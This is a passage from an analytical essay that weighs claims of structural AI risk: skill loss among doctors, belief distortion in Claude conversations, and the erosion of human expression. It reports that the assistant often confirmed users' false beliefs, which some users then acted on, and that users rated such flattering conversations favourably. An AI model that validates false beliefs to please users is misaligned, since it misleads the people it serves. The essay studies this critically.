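Roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort moral judgements or actions was rarer. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it immediately.

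About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

These rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can greatly distort the rate of such a rare category. If moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones, wrongly rating 5 per cent of them as severe would raise the severe count by half. Harm could also be more common than the researchers found, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and tell it. The study covers only one company's assistant, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it cannot show what happened to a person over a year.

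Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, people may have sent fewer ratings complaining about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

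### From individuals to society

The colonoscopy and Claude studies both describe mechanisms that involve AI. A doctor may search less carefully when software is also monitoring the procedure, and Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used it. Claude's users often asked for confirmation of a belief, received it, and then added to the belief.

A hospital can do a lot about the loss of skill on its own. It could have each doctor perform some examinations without AI and monitor the results, so this risk is not very structural. Anthropic could likewise train Claude to challenge false beliefs more often. But it might lose users to competitors, because users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average. If they moved to a more flattering assistant, Anthropic's reform would protect few of them. The ratings do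 not show whether they would move, so the single-actor test has no clear answer here.

Both colonoscopy studies have a baseline, though an imperfect one. The Claude study lacks the most useful comparison, which is what the same people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks an AI system whether to leave her husband might otherwise have received better advice, worse advice or none.

The claim about doctors is fairly easy to falsify in principle. Researchers could randomly assign centres to use AI or not, then measure all their doctors' detection rates without it after two years. If the rates were practically the same in both groups, the fear of lasting skill loss in colonoscopy would be mostly wrong.

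Hospitals can still correct the problem as long as someone measures performance without AI. Norway's national registry did, and Pedersen and colleagues used its data. The problem is harder to correct among Claude's users, because most of those who acted on false beliefs still held them and so had no reason to complain.

None of this establishes that society is losing the ability to govern itself. Sharma and colleagues note that losing a skill does not always mean losing power, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars may have GPS. They also say that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, because clear-headed people can lose influence if nobody needs their work.

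Multiplying the individual rates by the number of conversations does not measure the effect on institutions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Some of those people may suffer badly, but 76,000 private mistakes about partners, illnesses and conspiracies might have little effect on a country's institutions, while a few conversations with a finance minister might have a large one.

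Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link. Teams of people and AI might outperform people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Competition would then spread this way of working through the economy. To test the idea, researchers would have to find out whether these teams make decisions that their human members would reject on reflection, and whether organisations that use them displace those that don't.

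### The claim that AI is eroding human expression

Robbins and Blundell make one of the more serious versions of the claim that AI is hollowing out culture. Robbins and Blundell (2025), in *Losing Our Voice?*, argue that generative AI, which produces text, images and music, "will necessarily lead to an erosion of human expression". They give three reasons:

- *Distrust.* Someone who receives a love letter can no longer be sure that the sender wrote it.
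- *Devaluation.* When convincing imitations are cheap, people pay less for human work and take it less seriously.
- *Discouragement.* A man who writes clumsy poems for his partner may give up, or start using AI, if everyone else's poems are polished.

They also argue that AI cannot communicate or make art, because it has no feelings or opinions to express. This is a claim about what the words mean, so no experiment could refute it. It does not imply that human expression will decline, because people might write as many poems as before even if AI's poems are not really poems.

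The three reasons describe mechanisms that require AI, but these may not always work in the predicted direction, so "necessarily" is too strong. Robbins and Blundell accept that visibly imperfect human work could become more valuable for a while, as lumpy homemade biscuits did once factories made perfect ones. They answer that AI can learn to imitate the imperfections. This reply works well for text on a screen, but much less well for a concert or for a poem that someone writes at the kitchen table while the recipient watches.

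The claim does better on the single-actor test. A writer who refuses to use AI still faces the distrust, because her readers cannot know that she refused. Robbins and Blundell compare the discouragement to that of a cyclist who avoids drugs and may feel unable to win if everyone else takes them. They do not examine whether a common rule, such as reliable labels on AI-generated work, would reduce the harm, so only half of the test has an answer.

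They have no baseline. They cite a survey in which 92 per cent of students said they had used AI for essays, but this measures use of AI, not loss of expression. They also cite a prediction that music workers will lose a quarter of their income, but this is not evidence that the loss has happened. They don't say how large the erosion will be, when it will happen or what would show that they were wrong.

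It is also unclear whether people would lose the means to correct the problem. Kulveit and colleagues worry that they could. Earlier technologies changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it and pass it on, which tended to weed out ideas that were very bad for them. If AI did both, harmful ideas could spread without this check. For now, though, teachers can ask students to write in class, audiences can go to live performances, and publishers can demand evidence of how an author worked.

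Researchers have begun to test narrower claims. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views people expressed. Design Observer (2026) describes research by Adam Green on college admissions essays written before and after language models became popular. Green worries that students accept an AI-written account of their lives as their own story.

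These results concern particular kinds of writing, and extending them to a whole culture is a large step. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) takes a similar step from an experiment in which software repeatedly turned text into images and back until most of the variety had disappeared. The article concludes that cultural stagnation is a real risk but not inevitable, because artists and subcultures have always found ways to resist. People also do not normally use AI in a closed loop with nobody choosing what to keep.

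Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, offer a way to make such claims more precise. They distinguish between cultural effects that follow from how generative AI works and effects that depend on how people design and use it. For example, a system that answers by inference does not point readers to a source as an index does, but a company could still display sources with the answer. If Robbins and Blundell's claim is about an unavoidable effect, it should hold across countries and products with different rules.

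Their claim could be tested one part at a time:

| Part of the claim | What to measure | Baseline | What would count against it by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | How often people believe that the named author wrote a letter or poem | The same survey, starting now | Trust stays level or rises |
| Devaluation | What customers pay human illustrators | Pay in crafts that AI affects less, such as pottery | Illustrators' pay keeps up |
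| Discouragement | The share of adults who write, draw or make music for pleasure | The trend before 2022 | The share stays on or above that trend |

Each baseline has faults. Distrust may have grown before the survey starts. If illustrators take up pottery, they may drive down potters' pay and make illustration look healthier than it is.

Meaning is harder to measure than income. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) describes a common reply to the fear that AI will take meaning from people's lives: they can find elsewhere what they valued in work. A survey that asked only about work would miss any meaning they found elsewhere. Researchers would have to ask the same people about their lives as a whole, both before and after AI changed their jobs.

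Some scholars would object to any such test. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) presents culture "not as a variable to be measured" but as a space in which people make and dispute meaning. The warning is fair, since the number of poems people write reveals little about what the poems mean to them. But a test need not rely on counting. Critics could read unlabelled collections from 2015 and 2031 and judge which writers had more to say, although they might recognise the period. Someone who thinks no evidence could bear on the claim should not present it as a prediction.

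### How the five questions can mislead

The questions can make people dismiss a real danger because it is slow or unmeasured. In 1930 a doctor who suspected that cigarettes caused lung cancer would have had a plausible mechanism but very little data. The disease takes decades to develop, and the studies that convinced most researchers began to appear in 1950. By then millions of people smoked. A claim about culture could also be correct now but have little data behind it.

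A missing baseline should therefore count as a reason to collect one, and collecting it is urgent when the chance will disappear. Once every doctor in a country has trained with AI, nobody will be able to measure how well doctors there perform without ever having used it.

The questions also favour claims about dangers that institutions already monitor. Hospitals count growths and navies study submarines, but few organisations record how often people write to each other without help from AI. A claim may do badly mainly because nobody has collected the data needed to test it.

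Conversely, a precise claim can do well on these tests and still be false. In the late 1950s, American officials warned of a "missile gap", predicting that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The warning had a clear mechanism, a number and a date, which made it easier to check, and in 1961 satellite photographs helped to show that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles. The fear of AI-assisted submarine tracking may also turn out to be false.

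Some invented numbers show how these errors combine. Suppose people make 100 claims of structural risk and 10 of them are true. Someone using the questions would accept 7 of the 10 true claims and 18 of the 90 false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Rejected | 3 | 72 | 75 |

An approved claim would have a 28 per cent chance of being true, compared with 10 per cent before anyone asked the questions. Most approved claims would still be false, and 3 of the 10 real dangers would be rejected.

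Nobody knows the real error rates, because nobody has tried the five questions on a large set of past warnings. Researchers could do this with old predictions about technology, using only the evidence available at the time. Ideally, the assessors would not know which predictions came true, though this would be difficult with famous cases such as cigarettes. Several assessors should also answer separately, since the questions are of little use if careful people disagree about the same claim.

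The answers should not be added up into a score out of five either. A rejected claim in this example still has a 4 per cent chance of being true. A government can reasonably ignore a 4 per cent chance that clumsy poems will become rarer, but a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war would justify a great deal of work.
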